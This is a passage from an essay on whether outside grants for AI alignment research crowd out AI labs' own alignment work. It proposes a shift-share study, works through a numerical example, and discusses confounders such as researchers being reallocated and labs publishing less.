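OpenAI's plans in 2023 are more suggestive. Farrow and Marantz report that Altman had been talking about endowing a prize for alignment research, but that spring he stopped mentioning it and argued for an in-house team instead. This suggests that OpenAI's leaders saw paying outsiders and doing the research in-house as alternatives. But they were choosing how to spend their own company's money, and might not have reacted the same way to a prize funded by somebody else.

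### A study that could be done now

A researcher could compare types of alignment research that gained different amounts of outside money. Public data on grants are already available, for example in Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants. For the labs, the researcher could extend Delaney and colleagues' count of papers to the present, using similar categories.

Funders may choose areas that labs neglect or that suddenly look promising to everyone, so comparing the labs' papers with the grants each category actually received would not be enough. The researcher could instead use what economists call a shift-share design, predicting the grants from how each funder divided its money in earlier years. If a funder gave 80 per cent of its money to interpretability in 2022 and 2023, the researcher would assume that it gives 80 per cent of its later, larger budget to interpretability too.

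Suppose there are two funders, which each gave $10 million at first. Funder A's budget then grows sixfold while Funder B's stays the same. The amounts are in millions of dollars:

| | Interpretability | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Funder A, at first | 8 | 2 |
| Funder B, at first | 2 | 8 |
| Total at first | 10 | 10 |
| Funder A, predicted later | 48 | 12 |
| Funder B, predicted later | 2 | 8 |
| Predicted total later | 50 | 20 |

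Predicted grants grow to 5 times their original level for interpretability and to twice their level for theory. (The example needs more than one funder. If Funder A were the only one, both categories would grow sixfold and there would be nothing to compare.)

The researcher would then see how the labs' own output changed. If the number of lab papers tripled in both categories, the extra outside money had no visible effect. If it only doubled in interpretability but tripled in theory, the estimated effect would be

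(ln 2 − ln 3) / (ln 5 − ln 2) = −0.44

A 10 per cent increase in outside money for a category leads to about 4 per cent fewer lab papers in it. An increase in lab papers would be evidence of crowding in.

Comparing categories within the same labs removes the effects of anything that influences all their alignment research equally, such as a higher share price or general alarm about AI, but not the effects of news that matters more for one category. For example, the Hugging Face breach probably made research on controlling AI agents more attractive to both labs and funders. The researcher could stop the main analysis at June 2026 and check whether the labs' output in each category moved in parallel before grants began to grow in 2024.

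Delaney and colleagues' 80 papers come to only about one per lab, category and year, which is far too few to detect a modest effect. The study would need broader categories and a wider search, including preprints (papers posted before formal review) by anyone employed at a lab. Finke suggests weighting papers by their number of authors. Weighting them by the share of authors who work at a lab would also deal with the many joint papers. A paper by one lab employee and three fellows on a foundation's grant would then count as a quarter of a lab paper.

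The study could also exaggerate crowding out if labs move researchers between categories. Suppose a lab responds to grants for interpretability by writing five fewer papers on it and five more on theory. The difference between the two categories changes by ten papers, but the lab's total stays the same. The researcher should also report each lab's total output, even though other changes at the lab affect it too.

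Increasing secrecy is harder to deal with. If the areas where labs stop publishing are mainly those where outside groups are strongest, perhaps because those areas have become commercially valuable, the study would show crowding out even if the labs were still doing the research. Audited compute figures for each type of research would show whether the labs had cut back, and would allow an estimate in dollars instead of papers.
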